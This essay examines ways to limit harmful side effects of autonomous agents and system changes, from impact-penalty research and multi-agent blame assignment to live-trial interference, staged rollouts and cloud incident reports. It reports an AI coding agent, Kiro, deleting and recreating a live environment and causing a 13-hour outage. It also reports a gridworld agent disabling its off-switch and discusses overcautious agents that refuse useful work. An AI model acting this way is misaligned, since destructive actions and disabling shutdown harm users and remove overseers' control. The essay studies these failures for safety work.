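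| Putting a rescued vase back on the belt | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Blocking a pallet on its way to a person | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The agent without a penalty passed the last two tests, which penalised agents could fail because of the penalty itself. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests too if it used the stepwise baseline and also counted increases. The attainable-utility penalty worked with as few as five random goals, which supports their idea that very different goals depend on the same things.

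In these experiments, the agent never reached the goal when the penalty's scale, *λ*, was greater than 1. Reaching the goal ends the run, and the agent cannot achieve anything else afterwards, so the penalty equals *λ*. The agent therefore receives 1 − *λ*, which is less than the 0 it gets for standing still.

A version that learned by trial and error, without a model for planning ahead, disabled its off-switch unless the setting was above 1. No single setting would have both stopped this agent from disabling the switch and let it finish its tasks in the other worlds.

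Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Tadepalli later tested the method in SafeLife, a set of larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells spread and die out by themselves. The agent, trained with a penalty that used a single random goal, completed its tasks and avoided many side effects with a modest loss in performance. SafeLife has far more moving parts than the five small worlds, but these are cells that follow fixed rules and do not plan in response to the agent.

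### How strong to make the penalty

Designers often start with a high *λ* and lower it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that the agent can go straight from doing nothing to doing harm. In the backup example, the harmless switch to hourly copies earns 0.5 and has a penalty ratio of 0.3, so the agent makes it once *λ* falls below 1.67. Suppose a harmful change also earns 0.5 but has a ratio of 0.32, so the agent makes it once *λ* falls below about 1.56. If a designer lowers *λ* from 2 to 1.5, the agent goes from rejecting both changes to accepting both, and the designer skips the values between about 1.56 and 1.67, where it would accept only the harmless one.

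If the harmful change has the lower ratio, no value of *λ* works. Lindner and colleagues illustrate this with a chemical plant whose penalty depends on the mass of waste it releases. One reaction produces a lot of harmless oxygen and another produces a smaller amount of poison. The poisonous reaction therefore gets the smaller penalty, and raising the penalty enough to stop it shuts the plant down. A strong penalty also discourages good side effects, such as capturing carbon dioxide at no extra cost.

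*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed *λ* with one that the system adjusts as it runs, so the designer does not have to guess the right value in advance. The method also guarantees a limit on how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run. This is weaker than soundness, because if the permitted rate is 1%, a system that makes 1,000 changes may still do harm about ten times. The system also cannot adjust to harm that it does not observe, such as late salaries in another company.

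### Can a cautious agent still be useful?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubted that any penalty could require no knowledge of human values, prevent every catastrophe, and still leave the agent able to do something useful. The first two conditions are easy to meet without the third. If an agent can receive a reward of at most 1 and is penalised 1.01 for every action, it will do nothing, which is perfectly safe and requires no knowledge of human values.

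Shah also gave a more realistic case, based on the version of the method that Turner proposed in 2018. In that version, the agent measured its impact in units of some tiny action, such as making one paperclip, and was allowed only a limited number of units. But almost anything an agent does may make people slightly more or less likely to switch it off. Being switched off would end its ability to pursue any goal, so even a small change in the chance of it happening could use up all the allowed units.

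Turner replied that this sensitivity is partly an advantage, since it gives the agent a reason to avoid whatever its overseers would disapprove of. The designer can start with a very small budget and raise it until the agent becomes useful. Turner also argued that the ordinary reward still guides the agent, so an agent rewarded for paperclips will make some, and that nobody had yet named a goal the agent could not pursue with low impact. He accepted that people could not ask such an agent to solve all their problems. Shah answered that a method that relies on approval is no longer independent of human values, but acknowledged he had not proved the three conditions incompatible.

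Turner's reply is more persuasive for a single agent and its owner than for shared infrastructure. The agent has a reason to keep the approval of whoever can switch it off, but the payroll office has no way to do so. Raising the budget step by step also reveals a harm only after the agent has caused it, and only if somebody is watching where it occurs.

On AXRP, Krakovna mostly agreed with Shah that a useful measure probably has to include some human preferences, for example by weighting some states more than others. She did not consider this a serious flaw, and thought a separate penalty would at least make it easier to see what the agent is trying to avoid. But somebody then has to know that payroll matters, and a general penalty was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

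Arbital describes a different problem in densely connected systems, where every action may have some effect on everything. If the penalty only counts how many things an action affects, every action receives the maximum penalty, so the penalty no longer influences which one the agent chooses. A cautious agent could therefore become reckless as it learns more about its surroundings, because it discovers connections that its earlier model left out.

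In the sushi test, the agent could not return to the starting state whatever it did, so the simplest reachability penalty was always at its maximum of 1. The agent behaved much as it did with no penalty and usually left the sushi alone, so it passed the test for reasons unrelated to the penalty.

The result is different if doing nothing carries no penalty and every other action carries the maximum, say 0.4. An agent that can earn 0.3 from a harmless change then does nothing, while an agent that can earn 0.5 from a harmless change or 0.6 from a harmful one chooses the harmful one. This penalty causes false refusals when rewards are small and false approvals when they are large. Lindner and colleagues expect a similar problem in environments that react strongly to ordinary actions, where agents either stop acting or act with too little restraint. The problem gets worse as agents become better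 at predicting the consequences of their actions.

Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing probabilities instead of exact outcomes. A backup job changes the timing of millions of packets, but so does everything else on the link. If the chance that payroll is late stays at 2% with or without the job, the penalty should be zero. If the job raises that chance to 10%, the agent should be penalised for the increase. Lindner and colleagues knew of no working version when they wrote. The approach also requires someone to choose "payroll is late" as the outcome to measure.

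Arbital and Lindner et al. both propose that the agent consult a person when the penalty is high. This could allow some useful changes that the agent would otherwise refuse, but it delays each of them. On a busy link, where nearly every change affects other users, the agent might have to ask about nearly every change.

### Dividing a joint penalty among robots

Large penalties on individual actions do not help when each action is harmless alone. In a warehouse, one robot carrying a large shelf through a narrow corridor causes no trouble, but several at once block the way for human workers. Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, divide the penalty for such a joint effect among the robots. The method has four steps:

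1. Each robot plans its own task and ignores side effects.
2. A central monitor calculates the joint penalty that these plans would cause together.
3. The monitor works out how much each robot could have reduced the penalty by changing only what it controls, such as the size of the shelf it carries, and divides the penalty accordingly.
4. Each robot plans again, with its task as the first priority and its share of the penalty as the second.

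Let *P* be the joint penalty, *Pᵢ* the lowest joint penalty that robot *i* could have achieved while the others stayed the same, and *P*max the highest penalty possible in any situation. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the shares are

*bᵢ* = ½ × (*P*max + *P* − *Pᵢ*)

share of robot *i* = *P* × *bᵢ* / Σ*bⱼ*

On the storage link, the penalty is 1 if payroll is late and 0 otherwise. With two changes and a load of 110, either agent could have prevented the delay, so each has *b* = 1 and a share of 1/2. With three changes and a load of 130, none of the three agents could have prevented it alone. Each has *b* = 1/2 and a share of 1/3, so the method still assigns the harm that the simple counterfactual formula misses.

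However, the formula also penalises bystanders. If an agent that changed nothing, and could not have helped, is added to the case with a load of 110, the values of *b* are 1, 1 and 1/2, so the bystander receives a fifth of the penalty. Rustagi and Saisubramanian intend the formula to penalise robots less if they are already doing their best, but it does not reduce their share to zero.

The experiments used three simulated settings, with five layouts of each. In one, underwater robots carry chemical samples past coral, which can be damaged if several robots come close together. In another, robots cook soup and have to keep ingredients away from smelly rubbish bins. The third is the warehouse. When half of the robots replanned, the method reduced the side effects more than the alternatives did, across a range of team sizes.

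The method's running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of robots, far more slowly than the number of joint actions. With 100 robots, the basic version took about 4 minutes for the coral, 12 for the warehouse and 205 for the kitchen. A version that also learns to predict penalties in situations it has not met took about 6, 19 and 288 minutes. Nearly five hours is acceptable for planning the next day's work but too slow for policies that change every few minutes.

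Rustagi and Saisubramanian also tested this learning version on two real robots in a space where avoiding every side effect was impossible. The robots were in a harmful situation 40.33% of the time when they ignored side effects and 10.33% with the new method. A rival method that treats other robots as part of the environment did worse than ignoring side effects, at 46.83%. The improvement is large, but the experiment used only one map and two robots.

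Because each robot puts its task first, the method does not stop robots from acting, but it also allows harm whenever avoiding it would interfere with the task. Some side effects remained in the simulations even when every robot replanned. That may be acceptable when workers have to wait briefly in a corridor, but probably not when salaries are paid late. The method also assumes that the robots cooperate, that their side effects never interfere with each other's tasks, and that the monitor already has a definition of what counts as a side effect. The second assumption fails on the storage link, where an overload slows down agents A and B as well as payroll.

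A monitor needs information about people who are not present. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) tested language-model agents on tasks designed to make harm possible. They found that about 44% of the favours the agents did for one another hurt an absent team, even though a safe alternative existed.

### From gridworlds to crowded systems

Small simulated worlds are useful for exposing bad designs. Krakovna said on AXRP that their simplicity makes it clear what the agent ought to do, and that building an example forced her to make vague ideas precise. If a penalty leads an agent to take a person's sushi in a world with nothing else in it, nobody should trust that penalty on a network with thousands of users.

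A pass is much weaker evidence, partly because the calculations become impossible as the world grows. Exact relative reachability compares all pairs of states. Twenty pending changes can be combined in about a million ways, which gives about a trillion pairs. Krakovna and colleagues consider the exact measure unworkable beyond gridworlds and suggest using a sample of representative states. Attainable utility preservation needs only one learned function for each extra goal, so it should scale better. But a sample of states or goals can omit the one that payroll depends on.

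Schimpf and Fluri point out that these agents have to learn what they can reach or achieve before the penalty works properly. What they learn in a simulation may not carry over to the real system, and they can do harm while learning on the real system. The methods also largely assume that the agent can see the whole state of its world. On shared infrastructure, an agent usually cannot see other companies' plans, and its prediction errors accumulate as it looks further ahead.

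Schimpf and Fluri's argument about other agents concerns a later method of Krakovna's, which rewards an agent for keeping future tasks achievable, but only those that would also have been achievable if it had done nothing. If agent A stops another agent from wrecking the storage link, tasks that need the link don't count towards the reward, because they would have been impossible had agent A done nothing. Agent A then earns nothing for keeping the link usable, and can harm payroll without losing any reward. Schimpf and Fluri have not tested this argument, though it would be easy to test in a gridworld with two agents.

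Lindner and colleagues recommend testing penalties in a series of environments that increasingly resemble the one where the agent will work. For a shared system, the later environments would need other agents that change their policies in response, because several of the failures above appear only when others react.

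## Trials of a change on part of a live system

An operator can test a change on a live system by applying it to a few units, such as servers, customers or whole towns, leaving the rest alone and measuring the difference. If chance decides which units get the change, the two groups should be alike on average in every other respect, so the untreated group serves as a baseline. The operator doesn't have to list who depends on what. The trial also shows how people and programs react to the change, whereas a simulation contains only the reactions its designer built into it, and a replay of past use doesn't show how people respond.

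All of this rests on the assumption that treating one unit does not affect another. That is nearly true when the change is a new colour for a website button. Statisticians call such effects between units *interference*, and it almost always occurs when units compete for a scarce resource.

### How sharing distorts a trial

Suppose ten offices share a network link that can carry 100 units of traffic. The link uses one unit to manage each open connection and divides the rest equally among the connections. Each office has one connection, so each gets (100 − 10) / 10 = 9 units. An update makes an office's software open two connections instead of one.

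| Offices with the update | Each updated office gets | Each other office gets | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 9 | – |
| 1 | 16.2 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| 5 | 11.3 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 8 | – | – |

In both trials, the updated offices get twice as much as the others. Yet once all ten have the update, each gets 8 units, less than before the update. In the trial with five updated offices, those five gain 2.3 units each and the other five lose 3.3 each, so more than half of the difference between the groups comes from harm to the offices without the update. An automatic check that compared the two groups would wrongly approve the update.

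The trial would lead to a good change being rejected in the opposite case, where every office already has two connections and one goes back to a single connection. That office gets 4.3 units while the others get 8.5. The change looks like a large loss, although each office would get 9 units if all of them made it.

In online marketplaces, a listing that becomes more attractive can take bookings from untreated listings, and according to *The Double Diagonal Estimator* (2026), this can distort the measured effect by a factor of two or more. *The Price of Isolation* (2026) cites errors of up to 230% of the effect in trials where both groups drew on shared budgets. Policies that learn can also interfere through their data. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) explains that if two recommendation algorithms train on the same records, the new algorithm's actions also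 influence the old one, so the baseline shifts.

### The French job-placement experiment

In 2007 the French government hired private agencies to give intensive help to graduates under 30 who had struggled to find work for at least six months. If the number of jobs is fixed in the short term, helping one applicant get a job may take it from another. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, tested for this effect with a two-step randomised trial. They sorted 235 local areas into 47 groups of five similar areas. In each group, they randomly assigned the areas to offer the programme to none, 25%, 50%, 75% or all of their eligible job seekers, with one area at each level. They then randomly chose which people within each area received the offer.

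Among people who had no job at the start, those offered help were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a long-term job eight months later than those in the same areas who were not offered it. But those not offered help were 2.1 points less likely to have such a job than job seekers in areas where nobody received help. People offered help were about as likely to have a long-term job as job seekers in those areas.

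Fewer than half of these people took up their offer, so Crépon and colleagues also estimated the effect on those who took part. Participants gained 3.6 points and other eligible job seekers in the same areas lost 2.1. An ordinary trial within each area would have measured the 5.7-point gap between them as the programme's effect. That would be 57 extra jobs for every 1,000 participants, when participants had gained only 36. There were also about 2,300 non-participants for every 1,000 participants, and 48 of them missed out on a job because of the programme, so the net effect was a loss of 12 jobs.

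The exact figure is too uncertain to carry much weight. Crépon and colleagues note that the true total could well be zero, and the estimated loss of 2.1 points was significant only at the 10% level. They found losses among men but not among women, and had no solid explanation for the difference. The differences between labour markets are better evidence. The loss reached 7.7 points in the weakest markets, where people competed for the fewest jobs, while the team found no significant loss elsewhere. *Does Job Search Assistance Reduce Unemployment?* (Cheung, Egebark and colleagues, 2025) also supports the finding with a similar two-level experiment in Sweden, in which help with job searches reduced unemployment among those who received it but displaced others.

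The French data also left out job seekers who did not qualify for the programme, such as people with less education. Some of them competed for the same jobs, so the total loss may have been larger.

### Designs that reduce interference

The French design worked because few people looked for jobs outside their own area. Only 17% of the eligible people who found work had to move for it. Operators can similarly group servers or customers that mostly affect one another into clusters, and apply a change to all of a cluster or none of it. *Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference* (Kim, Byun and Jang, 2026) mentions a pricing experiment at Airbnb in which clustering reduced the error.

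Clustering leaves far fewer units to compare. The French survey sample included nearly 30,000 people but only 235 areas. As clusters become more connected, the operator has to merge them to contain the interference, and each merger makes the comparison less precise. If every part of the system depends on every other part, the whole system is a single unit, and the operator has no untreated unit to compare it with at the same time.

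The operator can still apply the change to the whole system at some times and withdraw it at others, a design called a *switchback*. However, effects can last into the next period. After the overload on the storage link, the queue took twenty minutes to clear, so if the change were on for one hour and off for the next, payroll could still suffer for the first twenty minutes of the off hour. Switching once a day reduces the error from this carryover, but a month then gives only 30 periods instead of 720. Switchbacks also miss slow reactions. Kim and colleagues note that drivers for a ride-hailing company may take about two months to respond fully to a lasting incentive.

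Another option is to vary the treated share across many separate systems, as Crépon and colleagues did, and extrapolate to treating everyone. The shares must differ enough for their effects to be told apart. In the French trial, eligible graduates made up on average only 19% of young job seekers, so raising the treated share of graduates from 25% to 75% added just 9.5 percentage points to the share of all young job seekers offered assistance. The trial could not establish whether the losses grew with the treated share.

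A system may also have several kinds of interference at once. *Choosing Online Experiment Designs under Interference in Ads, Recommendations, and Member-Experience Systems* (2026) models the effect of a full launch as the sum of a direct effect and the effects of users' networks, shared budgets and the previous period. Clustering users by friendship does not help if all the clusters share one budget.

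In *Minimax-Optimal Static Estimators under Interference*, Delarue and Lobel (2026) prove a limit on what a simple trial can establish. In their model, each unit has *d* neighbours and an outcome between −1 and 1, and giving the change to one neighbour can move that outcome by at most *δ*. Each unit has an even chance of getting the change, and the analyst weights each outcome based only on whether that unit got it. When *δ* is at least 2/*d*, no such method has a smaller worst-case error than always reporting an effect of zero.

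In one example, five units all affect one another, and each unit's outcome is 1 minus half the number of other units that get the change. When one to four units get the change, their outcomes are 0.5 higher than those of the rest. Yet giving it to all five lowers every outcome from 1 to −1.

The threshold for *δ* is 0.5 with four neighbours but only 0.02 with 100, so in a dense system, influences too small to notice one at a time can make a simple trial worthless. This is a worst-case result, and an analyst who knows how the link divides its capacity among the ten offices can calculate the right answer. Without such knowledge, Delarue and Lobel suggest measuring the outcome with everyone treated and using assumptions to put limits on what it could have been with nobody treated. This avoids interference but gives up the main advantage of a safety trial, which is that only a few people face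 the risk.

### How many clean trials rare harm requires

Even without interference, a small trial provides little evidence about rare harm. Suppose a change does harm with probability *p* in each independent trial. The chance that *n* trials all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the harm rate is below a limit, *n* must be large enough that a change exactly at the limit would get through cleanly at most 5% of the time:

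(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

The operator needs about 3,000 clean trials for a limit of 1 in 1,000, and about 3 million for a limit of 1 in a million.

The trials must also be independent. Three thousand servers on one overloaded link in the same hour succeed or fail together, so they are closer to one trial than to 3,000. If 235 separate clusters all show no harm, the operator can conclude only that the rate of harm per cluster is below about 1.3%. If the whole system is a single unit, the trials must run one at a time, and 3,000 trials of a day each take more than eight years.

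This test also refuses many acceptable changes. With a limit of 1 in 1,000, a change that does harm once in 10,000 trials is ten times safer than it needs to be, but it has a 26% chance of doing harm at least once in 3,000 trials and failing. A change that does harm once in 2,000 trials fails 78% of the time. The operator can reduce these false refusals by running about 6,300 trials and accepting up to two harmful results. This gives the same 95% confidence and cuts the 26% failure rate to about 3%, but it takes twice as long, and the operator may approve a change that has already harmed two people.

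### Staged rollout and automatic rollback

Cloud companies change their systems too often to collect thousands of independent trials for each change, so they use staged rollout. Microsoft's Azure cloud applies a change first in a test environment, then to a small "canary" group, a pilot group, a lightly used region, a busier region, and finally the remaining regions in two halves. If faults appear, the operator stops the rollout and *rolls back* the change, restoring the previous version. Stopping a harmful change at an early stage limits how many people it reaches, but an early stage without faults does not show that a change is harmless.

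When many rollouts overlap, it can be hard to tell which one caused a fault. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Gandalf*, describe the system that Azure uses for this. Azure had more than 300 rollouts a day, and about 45% of its clusters received several on the same day. Machines also failed for unrelated reasons. Gandalf works as follows:

1. It forecasts how often each type of fault should occur, using the previous 30 days, and flags any count more than four standard deviations from the forecast.
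2. On each machine, a fault counts as evidence against every change that arrived before it. If the same type of fault also occurred before a change arrived, that counts in the change's favour. Faults that soon follow a change carry the most weight.
3. It calculates what share of the machines with the fault had received the change during its rollout. If the share is below 80%, it dismisses the suspicion.
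4. It gradually reduces the suspicion of older rollouts, so that it does not blame them for new faults.
5. A classifier trained on past cases judges whether the fault affects enough machines and customers to justify stopping the rollout.

A fast version gives an answer in about five minutes, based on the hour before and after each change. A slower one takes about three hours and covers 30 days.

Over eight months in 2018, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in the software on machines that host customers' programs. Of its alarms there, 92.4% were correct, and no bad rollout caused a major outage. Gandalf also monitored more than 1,200 regional rollouts of the services that manage those machines. It raised 39 alarms, two of them false, and missed two real faults. Li and colleagues report a *recall* of 99.8% for these services, but recall normally means the share of real faults that a system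 catches, which here is 37 of 39, or about 95%. The reported figure is close to the share of Gandalf's approvals that were correct.

Gandalf's two false alarms were among more than 1,100 harmless rollouts, so it wrongly refused about 0.2% of them. It also cut the time rollouts took by more than half, because teams exchanged fewer emails to clear suspicious alarms. An automatic check on a closely connected system therefore does not have to slow it down, at least when one company owns the system and can measure all of it.

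Live trials can also expose harm that crosses from one component to another. One update to an Azure service caused faults in a different component. The team behind the update insisted that it had not caused the faults, and the release manager asked to bypass the alarm. A second alarm in the pilot regions led to an investigation, which confirmed that the update was at fault. In another case, a fault in one component appeared only after a new version of a second component reached a region in France. Checking either change separately could have missed the fault, but the rollout stopped after affecting only three customer subscriptions.

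*Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that checks every code and configuration change the company makes to its live services. Many of its checks compare machines that have the change with similar machines that do not, so daily swings in traffic affect both groups equally. Over one year, improvements to the checks reduced the false positive rate from 12.1% to 2.7%. Each false alarm had paused or reversed a rollout and lengthened the queue behind it. Engineers also stopped investigating checks that often raised false alarms, and sometimes asked to delete them, which can let harmful changes through. The paper gives no comparable figure for harmful changes that the checks missed, so it is unclear whether the improvements also made the checks worse at catching them.

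Meta's system uses past correlations to find services that depend on the one that is changing, and also runs those services' checks. This could protect a payroll office whose systems Meta monitors, but not a payroll office at another company. Comparing changed and unchanged machines is also misleading if they share a scarce resource, as with the ten offices. The comparison becomes impossible once no unchanged machines remain.

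### Guaranteeing limits on side effects

Data from a trial can also help an operator choose a policy that is unlikely to do harm when everyone gets it. Companies use the word *guardrails* for outcomes that must not get much worse while they improve something else. Cho, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *SNPL*, give the example of a company that sends text messages to keep its users but wants to limit the cost. Their method compares candidate policies with the existing one, and aims to recommend a policy only if every guardrail outcome *j* satisfies

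*Vⱼ*(new policy) ≥ (1 + *wⱼ*) × *Vⱼ*(existing policy)

Here *Vⱼ* is the average outcome, where higher is better, and *wⱼ* is zero or negative. The chance of recommending a policy that breaks any of these limits is at most *α*. For example, with *α* = 0.05 and every *wⱼ* = −0.02, the chance of recommending a policy that lowers any guardrail outcome by more than 2% is at most 5%.

The main difficulty is that the highest-scoring of 1,000 policies probably owes part of its score to luck. Analysts usually choose a policy using one part of the data and test it on the rest, or they require stronger evidence for every candidate. Both approaches can miss safe policies. Cho and colleagues instead limit how much any single observation can influence the choice, which lets them use all the data both to choose a policy and to test it. On real text-message data, this raised their detection rate for acceptable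 policies by up to 300% compared with other methods.

However, the guarantee assumes that observations are independent, so interference can invalidate it. It also covers only averages, so a policy that makes the service much worse for payroll can pass if thousands of other users each gain a little.

Kim and colleagues' method, ESGUARD, allows for interference and is designed to protect a particular group. In their example, a ride-hailing company pays drivers extra to work in certain zones, which can draw them away from neighbouring zones where passengers already wait longest. ESGUARD estimates the change in trips in those underserved zones. It then subtracts one margin for chance and another for bias, since the trial may never have tested the exact combination of neighbouring zones that would get extra pay under the plan. If the estimate is a loss of 10 trips and the margins are 15 and 5,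 the plan passes only if the company tolerates a loss of 30 trips.

Kim and colleagues tested ESGUARD in a simulation built from 3.1 million trips in New York. When the losses fell only on underserved zones, 0.06% of the plans ESGUARD selected broke the limit, compared with 16% of plans selected using the estimates alone. ESGUARD kept the existing policy in about a quarter of the runs, which was a false refusal whenever a safe and better plan was available. The protection can also fail if the payments affect zones beyond the immediate neighbours, because the model omits those effects.

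### Harms that a trial misses

Some harms appear only after the operator has moved on to the next stage. One Azure update caused crashes between 24 and 72 hours after it arrived. Gandalf detected it, but a fault in a payroll system that runs once a month can take much longer to appear. If each of Azure's seven stages lasted 30 days, a rollout would take seven months. That would have been far too slow in early 2018, when Azure had to repair serious security flaws in its processors. A fault can also have no effect until something triggers it, as happened at Google Cloud with code that had passed a region-by-region rollout.

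Rollback restores the software but not everything the software has affected. Another Azure update accidentally deleted an important folder. The fault appeared only when a later update needed the folder, and Gandalf attributed it to the later update. Rolling that update back would not have restored the folder. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that engineers used rollback to deal with 15.2% of incidents. This figure does not measure how often rollback fails, because some incidents had causes other than a recent change.

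Other harms begin only when enough of the system has the change. Suppose 50 programs share the storage link, which carries 70 of its 100 units of traffic, and an update adds one unit per program. The load is 75 when 10% of the programs have the update and 95 when half of them do, so neither stage delays anyone. It exceeds 100 when the 31st program gets the update and reaches 120 after the full launch. An operator who watches only for late payrolls gets no warning in the early stages. Recording the load as well would show it rising by five units for every 10% of programs updated, so the operator could stop in time, but only by knowing the link's capacity and how much traffic other agents plan to add.

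## Incident reports from Google Cloud and Amazon

Operators often lack such facts about their own systems, and their reports on major failures describe what can happen as a result. Google Cloud published a detailed account of its June 2025 worldwide failure. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, did the same for its October failure, which began in Virginia and lasted more than 14 hours. A much smaller AWS interruption that December involved an AI agent, and Amazon and the *Financial Times* disagree about its cause.

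### Google Cloud: a fault that appeared two weeks late

Programs that use Google Cloud send it requests, for example to read a file or start a machine. A system called Service Control checks that each sender is authorised and within its quota, the amount of a resource it may use. Each region has its own copy of Service Control and its own database of quota policies. Because quotas apply worldwide, Google copied every policy change to all regions within seconds.

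Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025), a page from an outage-tracking service, reprints Google's report. On 29 May, Google added new quota checks to Service Control and released the code region by region. The code would crash if it read a policy with certain fields left blank. But the faulty part ran only after a particular kind of policy change, and nobody made one during the rollout, so every region appeared healthy. Hochstein (2025), in *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up*, compares such a fault to a land mine.

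On 12 June, a policy change with unintended blank fields reached every region. Service Control crashed when it read the change, then restarted and crashed again, so requests failed. The outage affected more than 70 cloud products, as well as Gmail, Google Meet and other office software. Machines that customers had already started kept running.

As on the storage link, the harm came from a combination of changes. This fault required both the new code and the blank policy. Comparing Service Control before and after the code change would also have missed the crash, unless the comparison included a blank policy. A rule against blank fields would have stopped the policy change, but writing one would have required knowing that blank fields mattered.

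Google had built a "red button" to switch the new code off. Engineers found the cause within ten minutes and had switched the code off everywhere within 40. If this change had needed the same region-by-region rollout as the faulty code, the outage would probably have lasted much longer, so checks on emergency changes have to be quick. But in one of the largest regions, the fast recovery made so many copies of Service Control restart together that they overloaded the database they all read. That region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover. Service Control lacked the usual precaution, which is for each program to wait a random time before trying again, and longer after each failure.

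Much of the harm fell on people who had no say in either change. GitLab's *Incident Review* records 2 hours and 56 minutes of disruption at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects. Google's status page depended on the failed systems, so customers waited about an hour for the first notice. Some customers ran their monitoring on Google Cloud, and it failed along with the services it was meant to monitor.

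Google promised to copy policy data gradually in future and to put every change to critical programs behind a *feature flag*, a switch that turns new code on for a few projects at a time. It also promised that Service Control would *fail open*, meaning that it would let requests through if one of its checks broke. On 12 June, a broken quota check had instead blocked customers who were well within their quotas. If Service Control fails open, one customer could exceed its quota during a fault and slow down the others. Failing open is probably acceptable for a quota check, but not for a check that controls who may read a file.

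Hochstein, who writes a blog about software failures, questions some of these remedies. Google claims in its report that a feature flag would have exposed the fault before release. He asks how it would have done so, since the code had been in live use for two weeks without failing. He also asks what new problems might arise from copying changes to regions gradually. For example, if a customer's quota falls from 100 units to 50, regions that have not yet received the change will still allow 100.

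### AWS: a check that was out of date

The October failure began in DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services rely on. Programs find it through DNS, the system that translates names into machine addresses. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that a service of this size has hundreds of thousands of DNS records in each region, and software updates them constantly as machines fail or new ones become available.

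A program called the DNS Planner regularly produces a new plan that specifies which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, apply the plans independently, so that if one copy fails the others can continue. No person approves the plans, so each new plan is an autonomous policy change.

Before an Enactor starts to apply a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. With invented plan numbers, the failure went as follows:

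1. Enactor 1 picks up plan 5, confirms that it is newer than plan 4, and begins to update the records one after another. It runs into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner keeps producing plans. Enactor 2 picks up plan 40, confirms that it is newer, and quickly applies it everywhere.
3. Enactor 2 starts a clean-up that deletes plans much older than plan 40.
4. At the same moment, Enactor 1 reaches the record for DynamoDB's main address in the region and overwrites plan 40 with plan 5.
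5. The clean-up deletes plan 5 because it is so old. The record is now empty, and programs can no longer find DynamoDB.

Both Enactors followed their rules. Enactor 1's check was correct when it compared plan 5 with plan 4, but stale by the time Enactor 1 acted on it, because plan 40 was then in force. Such a check protects others only if nothing relevant changes between the check and the action.

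One repair is to compare the plans again whenever an Enactor updates a record, and to do both in a single step that no other Enactor can interrupt. This would refuse only outdated plans, so it would cause few false refusals, and it would add only one comparison per record. AWS promised to fix the fault but didn't specify how. The repair is harder for an AI agent whose plan depends on dozens of facts, because it would have to recheck all of them.

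The deletion also prevented every Enactor from applying later plans, so engineers had to repair the system by hand. They restored the DNS records after 2 hours and 37 minutes.

### How the recovery at AWS caused further failures

By then the failure had spread to EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines. EC2's management software holds a lease on each physical server and relies on DynamoDB to renew it, so the leases gradually expired during the outage. Customers' existing machines kept running, but EC2 could not start new ones on a server whose lease had expired.

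When DynamoDB recovered, the management software tried to renew the leases on a very large number of servers. Suppose it can complete 100 renewals a minute and each attempt expires after five minutes. It can finish 300 at once within three minutes, but if it divides its time equally among 10,000, each needs 100 minutes, so every attempt expires and has to start again. AWS calls this state "congestive collapse". Engineers had no established procedure for it. They eventually limited the incoming work, which let the software complete more renewals, and restarted some of the management machines. EC2 had all its leases back about three hours after DynamoDB recovered.

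The delay created a backlog of network settings for new machines, and the backlog made a safety check harmful. AWS's load balancers distribute traffic among machines and remove any that fail a health check. Some new machines failed only because their network settings had not arrived. The system removed them, returned them when they passed the next check, and removed them again. This switching overloaded the health checks and triggered automatic removals of much more capacity. Connections recovered after engineers turned off the automatic removals.

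The people harmed included callers to companies that use AWS's call-centre service, who heard busy tones, error messages or silence. In every AWS region, some users of Redshift, a data-analysis service, lost access because a defect made Redshift look up their user groups through a service in Virginia. An engineer listing the dependencies of a Redshift system in Europe could easily have missed its dependency on the Virginia service.

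AWS planned to limit how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when health checks fail. Like a fixed traffic limit on the storage link, this works even when the program it restrains is faulty or produces the wrong result. However, if many machines really do fail at once, some of them will stay in service. AWS also announced a test of EC2's recovery process, which its existing tests had not adequately covered.

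### Kiro: an agent's decision and an engineer's permissions

In mid-December 2025, AWS engineers let the company's AI coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a live system. *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (Rosner-Uddin, 2026), a *Financial Times* article based on four people familiar with the matter, reports that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". This interrupted a service that customers use for 13 hours.

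Two checks could have prevented this. By default, Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts, and AWS engineers normally need a second person's approval for such changes. But employees told the newspaper that the company's AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers who used them, and that nobody had required a second approval in this case. Amazon called the incident "user error, not AI error" and said the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

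In a public reply, Amazon blamed a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) and argued that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon added that no customer had asked about the interruption. This is weak evidence that nobody was harmed, since someone who can't open a spending report may try again the next day.

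The *Financial Times* also reported an earlier outage involving another of Amazon's AI tools. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in the company.

The two sides disagree mainly about what to call the cause of the December interruption. Amazon does not deny that Kiro deleted the environment. The deletion required both the agent's decision and the engineer's excessive permissions, so both were causes. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment by hand, but an engineer might not have chosen to. A permission check limits who may act but relies on that person's judgement about what to do, so it offers little protection if an agent with poorer judgement inherits the permission. Amazon told the newspaper that it had seen no evidence of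 more frequent mistakes with AI tools, but it gave no figures.

AWS afterwards required peer review for access to live systems. The Stack noted that Amazon did not say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent.

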